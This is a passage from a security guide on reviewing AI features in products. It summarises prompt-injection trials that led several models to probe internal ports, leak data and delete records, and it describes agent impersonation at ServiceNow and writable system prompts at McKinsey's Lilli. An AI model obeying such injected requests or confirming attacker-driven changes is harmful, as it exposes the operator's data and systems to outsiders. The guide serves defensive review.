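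In every case the attacker supplied the full internal address and the model only had to pass it on. The researchers ran ten trials per model and scenario in April 2026, one after another in a single conversation. They repeated the trials with a hardened prompt, which listed the permitted addresses and event identifiers and told the model to refuse everything else. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of ten, and the four direct columns cover the ordinary prompt.

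| Model | Port probing | Data leak | State change | Blind request | Planted review, ordinary prompt | Planted review, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
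| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hardened prompt stopped all the direct attacks on all seven models.

Deletion was the easiest attack and arguably the most harmful. The five models that failed at least one direct test failed this one in all ten trials, while port probing worked in only 32 of 70 trials. Perhaps a request to delete a test user looks like routine maintenance, while a request to probe a port looks like hacking. The API deleted records in response to GET requests, which web convention reserves for reading. The tool can send only GET requests, so the deletions would have failed with every model if the API had followed the convention.

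The planted review is a weaker attack than its scores suggest, at least in the published version. The assistant showed the users' details to the visitor who had asked about the concert, so the attacker would never have seen them. A review that triggered a deletion would work without the attacker seeing the assistant's output.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian changed the attack as well as hardening the prompt, so they can't be sure that the hardening amplified the attack on Llama, as they conclude. In the hardened version, they added a false claim to the review that the internal address was now on the permitted list. The attack on Llama rose from 6 to 10, which could be due to the improved review or to chance. GPT-oss fell from 5 to 0 against the same new text, so the hardening may well have helped there.

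They also write that the list of permitted addresses catches bad ones before the model's reasoning can act on them. This is misleading because the list was only text in the prompt, and the model had to apply it. A list in the tool's code would have rejected the internal address whatever the review contained.

### A flaw in the application, with odds set by the model

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had no failures in 40 direct and 20 indirect trials with the ordinary and hardened prompts. That is encouraging, but the researchers didn't try to write new jailbreaks or keep improving their texts against the models that refused. Sun and colleagues did keep improving theirs, and they used GPT-5.4, a later model in the same series. Their tasks were different, so their results don't prove that GPT-5.2 would have failed in TicketOracle, but they do make the absence of failures there less reassuring.

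The ten trials weren't independent, because each reply became part of the context for the next. Claude Opus 4.6's refusals to probe a port shrank from long explanations to almost a single word, which suggests that its earlier answers influenced the later ones. Of the 28 direct scores, 23 are 0 or 10. The models may be consistent, or the first answer may have largely determined the other nine, in which case ten trials provide little more information than one or two would.

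The scoring may also miss some successful attacks. Except in the blind scenario, an attack counted as successful only if the assistant made the request and repeated the result to the user. If the assistant had deleted a user without mentioning it, the trial would have counted as a failed attack. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also deliberately left out the usual address checks, so their scores can't show how many real products have the flaw.

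The chance that an attack works clearly depends on the model. In the same application, all 40 direct attacks succeeded with Llama and none succeeded with two other models. Shared conversations or strict scoring are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The flaw is in the application, because one change there would remove it for all seven models. If the tool accepted only an event identifier, and ordinary code checked the identifier and built the address, no model output could cause a request to the administrative API. The researchers didn't test this version, but the conclusion follows from how the code would work. Switching to GPT-5.2 would be a much worse fix, because the problem would return as soon as the shop moved to a cheaper model.

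### Which controls count as a boundary

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian sort defences into prompt, model, application and network layers. A reviewer can test each control by assuming that an attacker can make the model generate anything. A control that would still prevent the harm can count as a security boundary. Other controls may make attacks rarer, but the reviewer shouldn't rely on them to protect anything important.

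Prompt rules fail this test by definition, but they are still worth writing because they take little effort and stopped every direct attack on TicketOracle. The same applies to defences in the descriptions that a model reads when it chooses a tool. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) explores these defences and presents them as a complement to other protections, which seems right.

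The model's own refusals can also fail, and so can a second model that checks the first. Pedro and colleagues built such a checker to inspect database results before the chatbot reads them. *Words Become SQL* reports that it detected 99.55% of 1,120 malicious prompts, in less than half a second each. About five got through, and an attacker who finds one of those can reuse it.

Application controls can pass, provided that ordinary code enforces them between the model's output and the action. With SQL, for instance, the application can rewrite the model's query before running it, a technique that Pedro and colleagues propose. If customer 5 is logged in and the model writes `SELECT address FROM orders`, the application changes it to:

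`SELECT address FROM (SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 5) AS own_orders`

The database runs the model's query only on the customer's own orders, so a query for every address in the shop would return only the addresses this customer may see.

A boundary of this kind protects only against what it checks. Dataherald's ban on writing stopped deletions but couldn't prevent false answers, and a read-only account can still read another customer's address. The code that enforces the boundary can also be wrong, as the bypassed read-only tools show. For SSRF, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian advise first converting each address to a standard form, because the same internal address can be written in several ways, and then refusing internal destinations and unsafe redirects. If unsafe redirects were allowed, a permitted website could redirect the server to the administrative API.

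A reviewer can treat a product that monitors agents as an application control if it blocks tool calls using fixed rules. A product that uses another model to judge whether a call looks suspicious belongs in the same category as the model's refusals, regardless of how the vendor describes it.

Network rules can pass too, because the shop can block all outgoing connections from the server except to a short list of destinations, and this keeps working even if both the model and the tool's code fail. In TicketOracle, though, the request goes to localhost and never leaves the machine, so a firewall elsewhere on the network couldn't block it. The shop would need a rule on the machine itself, or would have to run the assistant on a different machine. It should also make the administrative API require a login, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend, instead of accepting requests based only on where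 they come from. Network rules do much less against SQL injection, XSS or a missing permission check, because the harmful data travels along connections that the product needs.

For endpoint B, the ticket page should enforce the boundary by encoding every note before displaying it. An ordinary review of that page could find the missing encoding even if the reviewer didn't know that a model writes the notes, which is a fair argument for keeping AI features inside ordinary review. But the reviewer would have to avoid assuming that text from the shop's own software is safe. A separate review of B would catch the problem only if the reviewer traced the summary to the staff member's browser.

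## How an AI feature changes the risk of existing keys, accounts and databases

The shop's ticket page became more dangerous when endpoint B began writing notes, although nobody had edited the page. Adding a new model can also increase the risk from keys, logins, database tables and request limits that the shop set up years earlier for less risky purposes. A reviewer who reads only the new feature's code may not check them.

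### A map key that opens Gemini

Suppose the shop's delivery page shows a Google map. The page contains an API key, a string that identifies which customer Google should bill, and anyone can copy it from the page's source. Google recommended this setup for years. Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* cites Google's Maps documentation, which tells developers to paste the key into the page. A security checklist for Firebase, Google's toolkit for app developers, states that such keys are not secrets.

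Joe Leon works at Truffle Security, which makes software that finds leaked credentials. In February 2026, the firm reported that some of these public keys had also become credentials for Gemini, Google's family of AI models. The change happens inside a project, which is Google Cloud's unit for grouping a customer's services, keys and billing:

1. A developer creates a key for Maps and publishes it in a web page, as instructed. By default the key is "unrestricted", so it works for every Google API that the project has enabled.
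2. Months or years later, a colleague enables the Gemini API in the same project, perhaps for an internal prototype.
3. Gemini now accepts the published key. Google sends no warning, and neither developer has done anything that the instructions told them not to do.

A stranger who copies the key can call Gemini at the shop's expense, or use up the shop's quota so that its AI features stop working. They can also access files and cached text that the shop stored through the Gemini API.

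Truffle searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of about 700 tebibytes of web pages, and found 2,863 keys that worked for Gemini. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google. One of Google's keys had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

Willison (2026), in a link post of the same title, notes that Truffle verified the keys by asking Gemini for its list of models. A successful reply shows that a key works, but not that its project had any private files to steal. The risk of a large bill therefore applied much more widely than the risk to data. Google's documentation now states that users can't download files they have uploaded, according to Tech Dev Notes' change log, *Gemini Docs* (2026), but someone with the key might still be able to ask the model what a file contains.

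The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) reports that Quokka, a mobile security company, separately found more than 35,000 Google keys in 250,000 Android apps. The count covers all Google keys found, but only those whose projects have Gemini enabled matter here.

Truffle reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025, and four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. On 1 December, Truffle sent examples from Google's own websites. The next day, Google reclassified the report as a bug and asked for the full list of keys. By 12 December, it had begun to block the exposed keys from Gemini and had promised to fix the underlying cause. It was still working on that fix on 2 February 2026, and Truffle's 90-day disclosure period ended on 19 February.

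Google has since changed a good deal:

- From 7 May 2026, Gemini blocked unrestricted keys that had been dormant for a long time.
- From 28 May, new keys made in AI Studio, Google's website for Gemini developers, were "auth keys". Each belongs to a service account, which is an account for software, and by default works only for Gemini.
- From 19 June, as Google announced on its forum, Gemini stopped accepting unrestricted keys altogether.

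Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) adds that Google's main console now makes developers choose at least one restriction for a new key. Together, these changes should stop an ordinary Maps key from gaining access to Gemini.

Google also planned to reject all keys of the older type in September 2026, but Tech Dev Notes recorded on 26 September that this notice had disappeared from the documentation, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that the plan took effect. The documentation had said that older keys with explicit restrictions would keep working until the September cutoff. A published key whose restrictions allow both Maps and Gemini may therefore still be a problem.

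Google emailed the owners of affected projects before the June deadline. One recipient wrote in a forum thread titled *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026" seems wrong* that they had checked every project in the organisation and still couldn't tell which key the email was about.

If the prototype in step 2 were endpoint B, a reviewer would probably record the credential that B uses and check that it was secret. That record would not include the map key. A thief who uses the map key calls Gemini directly, so the checks in B's code don't apply. The reviewer also needs to know which other credentials give access to the same model and stored files.

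### An old chat interface with agents behind it

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run IT support and other internal services. Its older chatbot, Virtual Agent, matches each message to one of a set of fixed workflows, such as filing a ticket. The Virtual Agent API lets staff use the chatbot from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. Each connection has a secret that identifies the outside program calling the API, and a rule that matches the person in the chat to a ServiceNow account.

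The newer Now Assist AI Agents application added connections that let outside software talk to AI agents. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found two mistakes in them. ServiceNow had given every customer the same secret, and the rule for matching a request to a user account required only an email address. Anyone who knew the secret could pose as any user in any affected organisation, without a password or second login factor.

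AppOmni calls the risk from these two mistakes alone "relatively minimal". Virtual Agent's workflows allowed only what their developers had defined in advance. The best attack AppOmni found at this stage was to message a human support worker in an administrator's name and ask for a new account. Even then, the replies went to an address the attacker didn't control.

The agents made impersonation much more useful to an attacker. ServiceNow had built a separate API through which outside agents could send requests to its own agents, and that API required a login. But internally it converted each request into Virtual Agent's format and put it in Virtual Agent's queue. Costello worked out the format and sent the requests through the older API, which didn't require that login. The requests started an internal workflow that would run any active AI agent the impersonated user had permission to run,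 even if nobody had made that agent available in a chat.

ServiceNow supplied every customer with an example agent that could create records in any database table. Posing as an administrator, Costello told the agent to create a user and give it the administrator role. He then got a password for the account through the normal "forgot password" page.

ServiceNow's agent asked for confirmation before each change. Costello couldn't see the questions, but waited eight to ten seconds and sent an approval. The agent accepted the approval through the same channel as the request, from the same false identity, so the confirmation step added no protection. This shows why it matters that Include Security's repaired chatbot asks for confirmation outside the chat.

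The agent carried out a clear request from someone whom ordinary code had already identified as an administrator, so training the model to resist prompt injection would probably have made no difference. In the notation used earlier, the faulty connections added anyone with the secret and an email address to the writers W(e), and the agents expanded the capabilities C(e) from a few fixed workflows to nearly anything an administrator could do.

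The old chat interface was only part of the problem. The shared secret came with the AI application, and ServiceNow had to patch both products. A careful review of the new application could have found the secret. Reviewers would have found it harder to notice that the old API led to the same queue as the new one, so the new API's login gave no protection.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. Within a week, ServiceNow had changed the secrets, removed the example agent and updated most of the systems it hosts for customers. The Hacker News (2026) gives the same timing. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. It includes an assessment from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which listed no known exploitation as of 14 January 2026. AppOmni calls the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found, but the company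 sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, which gives it a commercial reason to stress the severity.

The shop could repeat the mistake on a small scale. Suppose its staff already use a chat bot that recognises them by email address and tells them their shifts. An outsider who fooled the bot would learn when somebody works on Saturday. If the shop connects endpoint C to the bot, that outsider can also issue refunds.

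### Instructions in a database table

The consulting firm McKinsey has an internal AI platform, Lilli, that employees use to chat with models and search the firm's research. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, set an AI agent to attack Lilli without a login. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent found public documentation for more than 200 web API endpoints, 22 of which required no login.

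One of the 22 endpoints saved users' search queries to a database. Its developers had used placeholders for the values but had inserted the field names directly into the SQL command. Placeholders can't stand for column names, so the code should have checked each name against a fixed list. The agent put SQL where a field name belonged. Each of its first 15 attempts produced an error message that revealed more of the query, and then it began to receive live data.

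The flaw would be serious in any product, but it mattered more on an AI platform. According to CodeWall, the same database held Lilli's system prompts, and the flaw allowed writing as well as reading, so an attacker could have changed how Lilli answered everyone with one database command. CodeWall says an attacker could, for example, have altered financial advice or removed the rules that stop the model from revealing internal data. It doesn't claim to have changed any prompts itself.

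Companies usually review and test changes to program code before releasing them. A change to a database row can take effect immediately without review or testing, even if the row contains the rules that a model is supposed to follow. Many databases can record every change to a table, so CodeWall's statement that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail" is too strong as a general claim. But somebody has to decide that changes to the prompts are worth recording.

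McKinsey has confirmed much less than CodeWall reports. Its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), published on 11 March, confirms that a researcher told the firm about a vulnerability related to Lilli and that the firm fixed it within hours. It also says that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that this researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. The statement doesn't mention the 22 endpoints, the type of flaw or the prompts, so those details rest on CodeWall's account.

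The same is true of the amount of data. CodeWall lists 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. BeyondMachines' *Autonomous Agent Exploits SQL Injection in McKinsey AI Platform Lilli* reports that independent analysts noted the lack of screenshots or other proof and wondered whether the totals counted rows in the database rather than records the agent had retrieved.

The number of prompts is also uncertain. The Stack quotes a security director at another company who refers to 95 writable system prompts. In its own post, CodeWall gives 95 as the number of configurations, which include model settings as well as prompts, and doesn't say that an attacker could have changed all of them. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended the post before publication. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to gross errors, but this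 claim, like the post, comes from CodeWall.

Both accounts can be true, because the agent may have been able to read client data without doing so. The first real record CodeWall mentions is an employee's identifier. McKinsey's finding also depends on how much its logs recorded. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* sensibly uses "reportedly" for CodeWall's access and "allegedly" for its exposure of data, and keeps McKinsey's confirmation separate.

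Suppose endpoint C's system prompt instructs the model not to refund more than £50 without a manager's approval, and the shop stores that prompt in the same database as its orders. An attacker who finds an SQL injection in the old order form might now be able to delete the rule, if the form's database account can write to the table that holds the prompt. The shop should enforce the limit in the refund code anyway. It can also give the order form an account that can't change prompts, or keep the prompts with the program code, where changes go through the same checks as any other release.

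### What one request can cost

The order form costs almost nothing to run, so its request limit only has to protect the server from overload. A call to a commercial model costs money every time, and the same limit can permit a very large bill. OWASP lists this problem as unbounded consumption. A reviewer can estimate the exposure with a short formula:

cost per hour = requests per hour × tokens per request × price per token × fan-out

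One person with a short program can send five requests a second, which is light traffic for a website. If each request has 20,000 tokens of context and the model costs an illustrative $2 per million tokens, an hour of this traffic is 18,000 requests and 360 million tokens, and costs $720. The bill also depends on fan-out, the number of model calls that one request sets off, for example when an agent calls the model repeatedly or hands work to other agents. With a fan-out of ten, the bill is $7,200 an hour, or $172,800 a day.

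The example's input price is realistic. On 26 August 2026, ChangeRadar's *Google Gemini* (2026), a price-tracking page, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. The formula leaves out the higher output price. Answers of 2,000 tokens each would add $432 an hour, raising the total from $720 to $1,152. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at $0.25 per million input tokens, the same input would cost $90 an hour.

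Fan-out can also cost more than the number of calls multiplied by the cost of the first call. An agent normally resends the whole conversation to the model at each step, so the context keeps growing. If it starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with each of ten calls, the hourly cost is $10,440 instead of $7,200. Discounts for repeated text reduce the cost. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for instance, charged a tenth of its normal input price for cached text, plus a storage fee.

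An attacker controls the number of requests and, if the product accepts long messages or files, much of their length. The shop's developers set the fan-out and the number of documents retrieved. The provider sets the price and can change it without any change to the shop's code. Google announced that from 1 December 2026 it would send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and charge the newer model's rates, according to TecAdmin's *Gemini 2.5 Pro & Flash Shutdown on 1 Dec 2026* (2026). A cost estimate from the original review would then be out of date.

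### Stolen access to models

Some people want to use a model without paying for it. Small-scale abusers get a support chatbot to do other work, such as writing code, and endpoint A might attract them. Others steal the credentials behind the product. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November by Google Threat Intelligence Group with Mandiant, Google's incident response business, covers this credential theft. Mandiant had responded to several cases that year, at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport.

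In the most expensive case with published details, the thief made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges (Help Net Security, *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, 2026). That is at least 17 calls a second at roughly $2 each. A call in the example above costs four cents, so the thief or the thief's customers were probably using expensive models, very long contexts or both. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes the researchers as having seen charges of more than $100,000 in a single day.

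The thief in the $1 million case was supplying Jet Night, a service that resells access to models for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google's researchers believe Jet Night can make a profit only by using stolen keys. Resale increases the shop's risk because a reseller can pass one stolen key to many customers at once, which can run up a larger bill than a thief's personal use would.

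In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had switched its AI services off and the intruder used stolen credentials to switch them on. A company can therefore have this exposure before it builds any AI feature. An old cloud key with permission to enable new services may have looked fairly harmless when the worst likely abuse was slow and inexpensive, but an intruder can now use it to run up a six-figure bill the same day.

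Some attackers don't need a credential because they look for model servers and chatbots that are open to the internet without a login. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes decoy servers that recorded 35,000 such attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. A marketplace linked to the attackers sold access at a discount of 40 to 60 per cent. The session count indicates how actively attackers were searching, but it doesn't measure successful thefts from real companies.

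Small companies are less able to absorb such a bill. *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month. After somebody obtained their key, they received a bill of $82,314 for use on 11 and 12 February 2026. Google pointed out that customers are responsible for protecting their own credentials.

Truffle Security cites this bill as a consequence of the Gemini key problem, along with reports of bills for $10,000 and $1 million from people who contacted the firm. The firm may be right, but there is little evidence for it. Other people on Reddit claimed that the Mexican developers had published their key, the developers denied doing so knowingly, and nobody has shown that it began as a Maps key. The case is better evidence that a stolen key can quickly run up charges than of how thieves usually find keys.

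Spending alerts help only if somebody reacts to them. At $7,200 an hour, stolen access costs $86,400 if an evening alert goes unread for twelve hours. Thieves can also avoid triggering alerts at first, as one group in the Google report did by checking stolen keys with very small requests. A hard spending cap limits the loss, but an attacker can deliberately reach it to shut down the feature for everyone. For endpoint A, the shop could set a small allowance for each customer and a cap on the whole chatbot, since losing the chatbot for an afternoon would do less harm than a ruinous bill.

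### What to re-examine outside the new code

When the shop adds a model, its reviewer has to re-examine parts of the product that may have passed review years ago. For each part, the reviewer should ask what someone could gain from it now.

| Existing part | What to find out | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| API keys in the same cloud project | Which keys the model's API accepts, and whether any appear in web pages, apps or public code | Replace exposed keys, starting with the oldest; give the model a separate, restricted key |
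| Cloud accounts | Who can switch on AI services, including in projects that have no AI feature | Remove that permission from accounts that don't need it; watch for newly enabled services |
| Old chat, email and API connections | How each one identifies a person, and whether its messages can now reach an agent | Require a second login factor; ask for confirmation by a separate route |
| Agents that came with bought software | Which ones are active, and what they can do | Switch off the ones nobody uses |
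| Database accounts | Which ones can write to prompts, model settings or saved memories | Limit write access; record every change |
| Request limits | What an hour at the maximum permitted rate would cost | Set limits in money as well as requests, per user and overall |

Leon's advice on keys is to check every project in the organisation, because a forgotten prototype may have enabled Gemini in one that the product team never looks at. Billing data can reveal what the other checks miss. ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* reports Google's advice that security staff should review it as well as the finance department, since an unusual jump in costs may be the first sign of a stolen credential.

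A setting can look right and still not work. AppOmni warns that changing ServiceNow's account-linking option to require a second factor does nothing unless the script behind it also performs the check, so the reviewer should try to log in without the second factor. Usage metrics can also mislead a reviewer. Each of Google's new auth keys acts as a service account, but according to Google's documentation, the key's requests don't appear in that account's usage metrics. A reviewer who checked only those metrics would find no sign of theft, however many calls the thief had made.

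## How to find and record every AI endpoint

Leon advises checking every cloud project for a forgotten prototype, but that works only if somebody can find the prototype. Attackers sometimes have an easier time finding endpoints than the company does. At McKinsey, for example, CodeWall's agent reportedly found Lilli's web addresses in public documentation. A company looking for its own AI endpoints can combine seven methods, each of which misses something different. The helpdesk has four things to look for: the customer chatbot (A), the email summariser (B), the staff assistant (C) and the "ask your documents" button in the document service that the shop pays for.

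### Searching code and credentials

The reviewer first searches all the company's repositories, including configuration and deployment files, for the names of model libraries, the hostnames of model providers, and the settings that tell a program where to send its model calls. The settings matter because most agents and model libraries let a user change the destination with one environment variable, such as `OPENAI_BASE_URL` (Canale and Soulis, *Detecting Shadow AI*, 2026). The calls can then go to a different company without any change to the code.

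This is probably the best method to start with. It would find A, B and C, even if B had not run for a month. The code around each call also shows which tools the model gets and where its output goes. It would miss any script that an employee never added to a repository, and it would miss the documents button because the vendor holds that code.

Code search can also undercount endpoints. If A, B and C all send text to the model through one function that the shop's developers wrote, a search for the provider's name finds a single file. The reviewer then has to search for everything that calls the function, since each caller has its own inputs and tools. Searches will also return false matches from tests, tutorials and dead code, so somebody has to open each result.

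The volume of code shouldn't prevent an automatic search for AI endpoints. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) describes an automatic search for poor coding practices in 692 open-source systems containing 171,194 files. But the study covered only systems that already used LLMs, so it doesn't show how often a search would miss an AI feature entirely.

Secret scanning searches repositories and their full history, published web pages, mobile apps and build logs for strings shaped like a provider's keys. A match can lead to a project that nobody mentioned. The reviewer may have to check which services the key's project has enabled, as with the Maps keys that gave access to Gemini. Scanning misses programs that fetch their keys from a secure store or use a cloud account's identity instead of a key. It works best on projects that handle keys carelessly, and other methods tend to miss those projects.

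### Reading traffic, gateway logs and bills

For outbound traffic, the reviewer needs DNS logs, which record the names that computers look up, and logs from any proxy through which the shop's servers reach the internet. The reviewer compares both with a list of hostnames that belong to AI services. The list that Canale and Soulis published in November 2026 has 184 entries, and only 50 of them are for model providers. Another 25 are for aggregators, which resell many companies' models through one API, and seven are for relays, which pass calls on under a different domain. An earlier version lacked one of Anthropic's address ranges, so a company that copies such a list has to keep updating it.

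Traffic logs can reveal scripts that aren't in any repository, and they show that an endpoint is in use, but they don't show which program made a call. Canale and Soulis point out that an approved application and an unapproved script look the same in network logs if they call the same provider. If A, B and C share a server, the DNS log may contain one hostname for all three. The documents button wouldn't appear as a model call, because the vendor's servers call the model. Calls to a model on the shop's own hardware wouldn't appear either if the program making them runs on the same machine.

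Canale and Soulis also built a detector for Windows laptops and tested it on 12 imitation agents. It found all 12 in most runs, but it detected one agent that connected intermittently in only about one scan in three. Some providers share their internet addresses with unrelated websites, and the detector could identify those providers only during the one to five minutes that the laptop kept the looked-up name cached.

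The tests used a single laptop, and the researchers had fixed the detector after seeing earlier results, so these rates won't carry over to a company's servers. The results are still a good reason to keep continuous logs instead of occasional snapshots. The logs should go back far enough to catch a job that runs once a month.

Without the list of hostnames, a search for programs that behave like agents can also flag programs that don't use AI. Canale and Soulis tried two such rules, which flagged programs that held a connection open and ran commands. Both rules also flagged all three control programs, which ran the same scripts but connected to services unrelated to AI.

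An API gateway also provides a log of incoming requests and the product's API specification, a machine-readable file that lists web addresses and what each accepts. Addresses that appear in the log but not in the specification are worth checking because they may be old versions or unannounced features. Together, the log and specification would probably show the addresses of A and C, but the reviewer would still have to trace the code behind each address to find the model call. If A and C share a URL, they look like one feature. B has no URL, so it appears in neither source.

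An internal gateway for outgoing model calls would help more. The shop could send all such calls through it, give each AI endpoint its own gateway credential, and block direct connections to model providers. The gateway's log would then separate calls from A, B and C even on a shared server, but it would still miss the documents button.

Cloud records show which projects have AI services enabled and which have been charged for them. The list of enabled services shows where a model call is possible, including projects where an intruder switched the service on. The bill shows actual use, but small charges are easy to overlook. If B summarised 200 emails a day at 1,000 tokens each, the input would cost about five cents a day at the Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite price given earlier. The reviewer should therefore sort the bill by project and look at every project with any AI charge. Neither record covers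 services that employees buy with their own cards, or AI features included in the price of a software subscription.

### Scanning for model servers

An external scan can find open models that teams run on their own machines and have exposed to the internet. The scanner tries the ports that model servers normally use on each of the company's public addresses and examines the replies. Ollama, a popular program for running models, uses port 11434 and has no built-in login. A normal installation accepts connections only from its own machine, but the standard instructions for the official Docker image open it to other machines.

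*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best count of exposed Ollama servers. Its daily scans covered all of IPv4, the older internet address system, from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026, except for three days lost to failures. The count includes only addresses that returned a valid Ollama response.

| Measure | Addresses |
|---|---|
| First day | 10,473 |
| Highest day, 25 April 2025 | 16,821 |
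| Last day | 16,059 |
| Daily average | 13,254 |
| All different addresses over the year | 152,137 |

Xu and colleagues mention industry scans that reported more than 175,000 exposed servers. That is about 13 times the researchers' own daily average but fairly close to their total for the year, so the industry figure is probably a cumulative count of addresses seen over a long period. Even the yearly total may overstate the number of servers, because a server whose address changes can be counted more than once.

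Half of the addresses appeared on five or fewer days, and 26% appeared on only one. If a server is open for five days in a row, a company that scans every 30 days has a one-in-six chance of catching it, while one that scans weekly has a five-in-seven chance. Servers that stay online are seldom patched. For each of five known flaws, Xu and colleagues followed the addresses running a version older than the fix, and at most 2.9% had been upgraded by the last day.

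An external scan would find none of the helpdesk's endpoints, since A, B and C use a provider's models. External scans also miss servers on internal networks or unusual ports, and IPv4 scans miss IPv6 addresses. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) found one exposed Ollama server among IPv6 devices at the edges of networks. Its researchers warn against concluding that such servers are rare on IPv6, because these devices are mostly routers, which seldom host models. They also found that an open port is not enough evidence of a model server, so a scanner should check that the program behind the port serves a model.

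### Asking suppliers and staff

The documents button has escaped all six methods so far. To find it, the reviewer can start from the list of software that the shop pays for and ask each supplier:

- Which features send our data to a model, and which company runs that model?
- Are they on by default, and who can switch them on?
- What can the model read, and what can it do?
- Whose text can reach it, including people outside our company?
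- How will you tell us when any of this changes?

Suppliers' answers can be vague, and they go out of date with the next release, so an administrator at the shop should also check each product's settings for AI features.

NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), notes that AI inside purchased systems may be hard to identify, but it also advises that the methods for listing suppliers' services don't change when AI is involved. That advice seems too lax, because a supplier can add a model to a product an organization bought years ago without any change to the organization's list of suppliers.

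The shop should also ask its staff, but they may not disclose everything. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people worldwide, in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing their use of it. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a review of industry surveys written for operators of critical infrastructure, adds that unapproved AI applications often remain in use for long periods.

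These surveys give little indication of how many AI endpoints a product has. Most of the uses they cover are ordinary office work, such as drafting documents with a chatbot, which adds nothing to the product. An employee's private script that answers customers' emails does add an endpoint, but the surveys put both uses in the same category. They are evidence that a form sent to staff will miss some uses, but weaker evidence of how many.

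### Merging the lists

Each method identifies an endpoint differently. Code search gives a file name, traffic logs give a server and hostname, and the bill gives a cloud project. The reviewer then has to match the records that refer to the same endpoint. Credentials are often the easiest link, because the service account named in the code also appears in the cloud records. One record may also cover several endpoints, as when A, B and C share a hostname.

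Once the reviewer has merged the lists, the overlap between them gives a rough idea of how many endpoints are still missing. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, put them back and count the marked fish in the next catch.

Suppose a larger company finds 40 endpoints by code search and 30 in traffic logs, with 24 in both. It knows of 40 + 30 − 24 = 46. Code search found 24 of the 30 endpoints in the traffic logs, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the company's endpoints, then the total is

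40 × 30 / 24 = 50,

which leaves about four that neither method found. Chance alone makes this figure uncertain. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small samples, gives 49.8 with a standard error of about 2.7, so a total of 55 would be unsurprising.

The calculation treats the two methods as independent, but in practice they tend to find the same well-run endpoints. A feature built by the main development team probably has its code in the usual repository and sends its traffic through the usual proxy, while a contractor's script on an old server may use neither.

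To see how much this matters, imagine a company with 80 endpoints, half of them well run and half neglected. Each method finds 80% of the well-run ones and 20% of the neglected ones:

- Each method finds 32 + 8 = 40 endpoints.
- Both methods find 64% of the well-run endpoints and 4% of the neglected ones, which is about 27 in total.
- The company therefore knows of about 53 endpoints and estimates a total of 40 × 40 / 27, or about 59.

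It believes that six endpoints are missing when 27 are. More generally, let p and q be the chances that the first and second methods find a given endpoint. On average, the estimate comes out near the true total multiplied by

(average of p × average of q) / (average of p × q).

When p and q rise and fall together, the bottom of the fraction is larger than the top, so the estimate is too low. Endpoints that neither method could find, like the documents button, don't affect the estimate. For the company with 46 known endpoints, 50 is therefore a likely minimum.

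Some mistakes push the estimate up instead. If the reviewer failed to match four of the 24 shared endpoints, the overlap would fall to 20 and the estimate would rise to 60. The estimate would also be too high if the two methods covered different places. Code search and supplier questionnaires, for example, find almost none of the same endpoints, however complete each one is.

A third method can test the estimate. Secret scanning is a good choice because it works best where developers were careless. If it found seven new endpoints when the estimate allowed for only four, the company would know the estimate was too low. Finding none would be mildly reassuring.

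### The endpoint register

The merged list becomes the endpoint register, with one entry for each AI endpoint. The entries below are for the invented helpdesk, and their teams, models, limits and dates are also invented.

| Field | A: customer chatbot | B: email summariser | C: staff assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Accounts team | Support tools team | Support tools team |
| Model and version | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
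| Writers | Customers; authors of help articles | Anyone who can email the shop | Support staff; anyone who can email the shop, through B's notes |
| Data read | Public help articles | The new email | All ticket notes |
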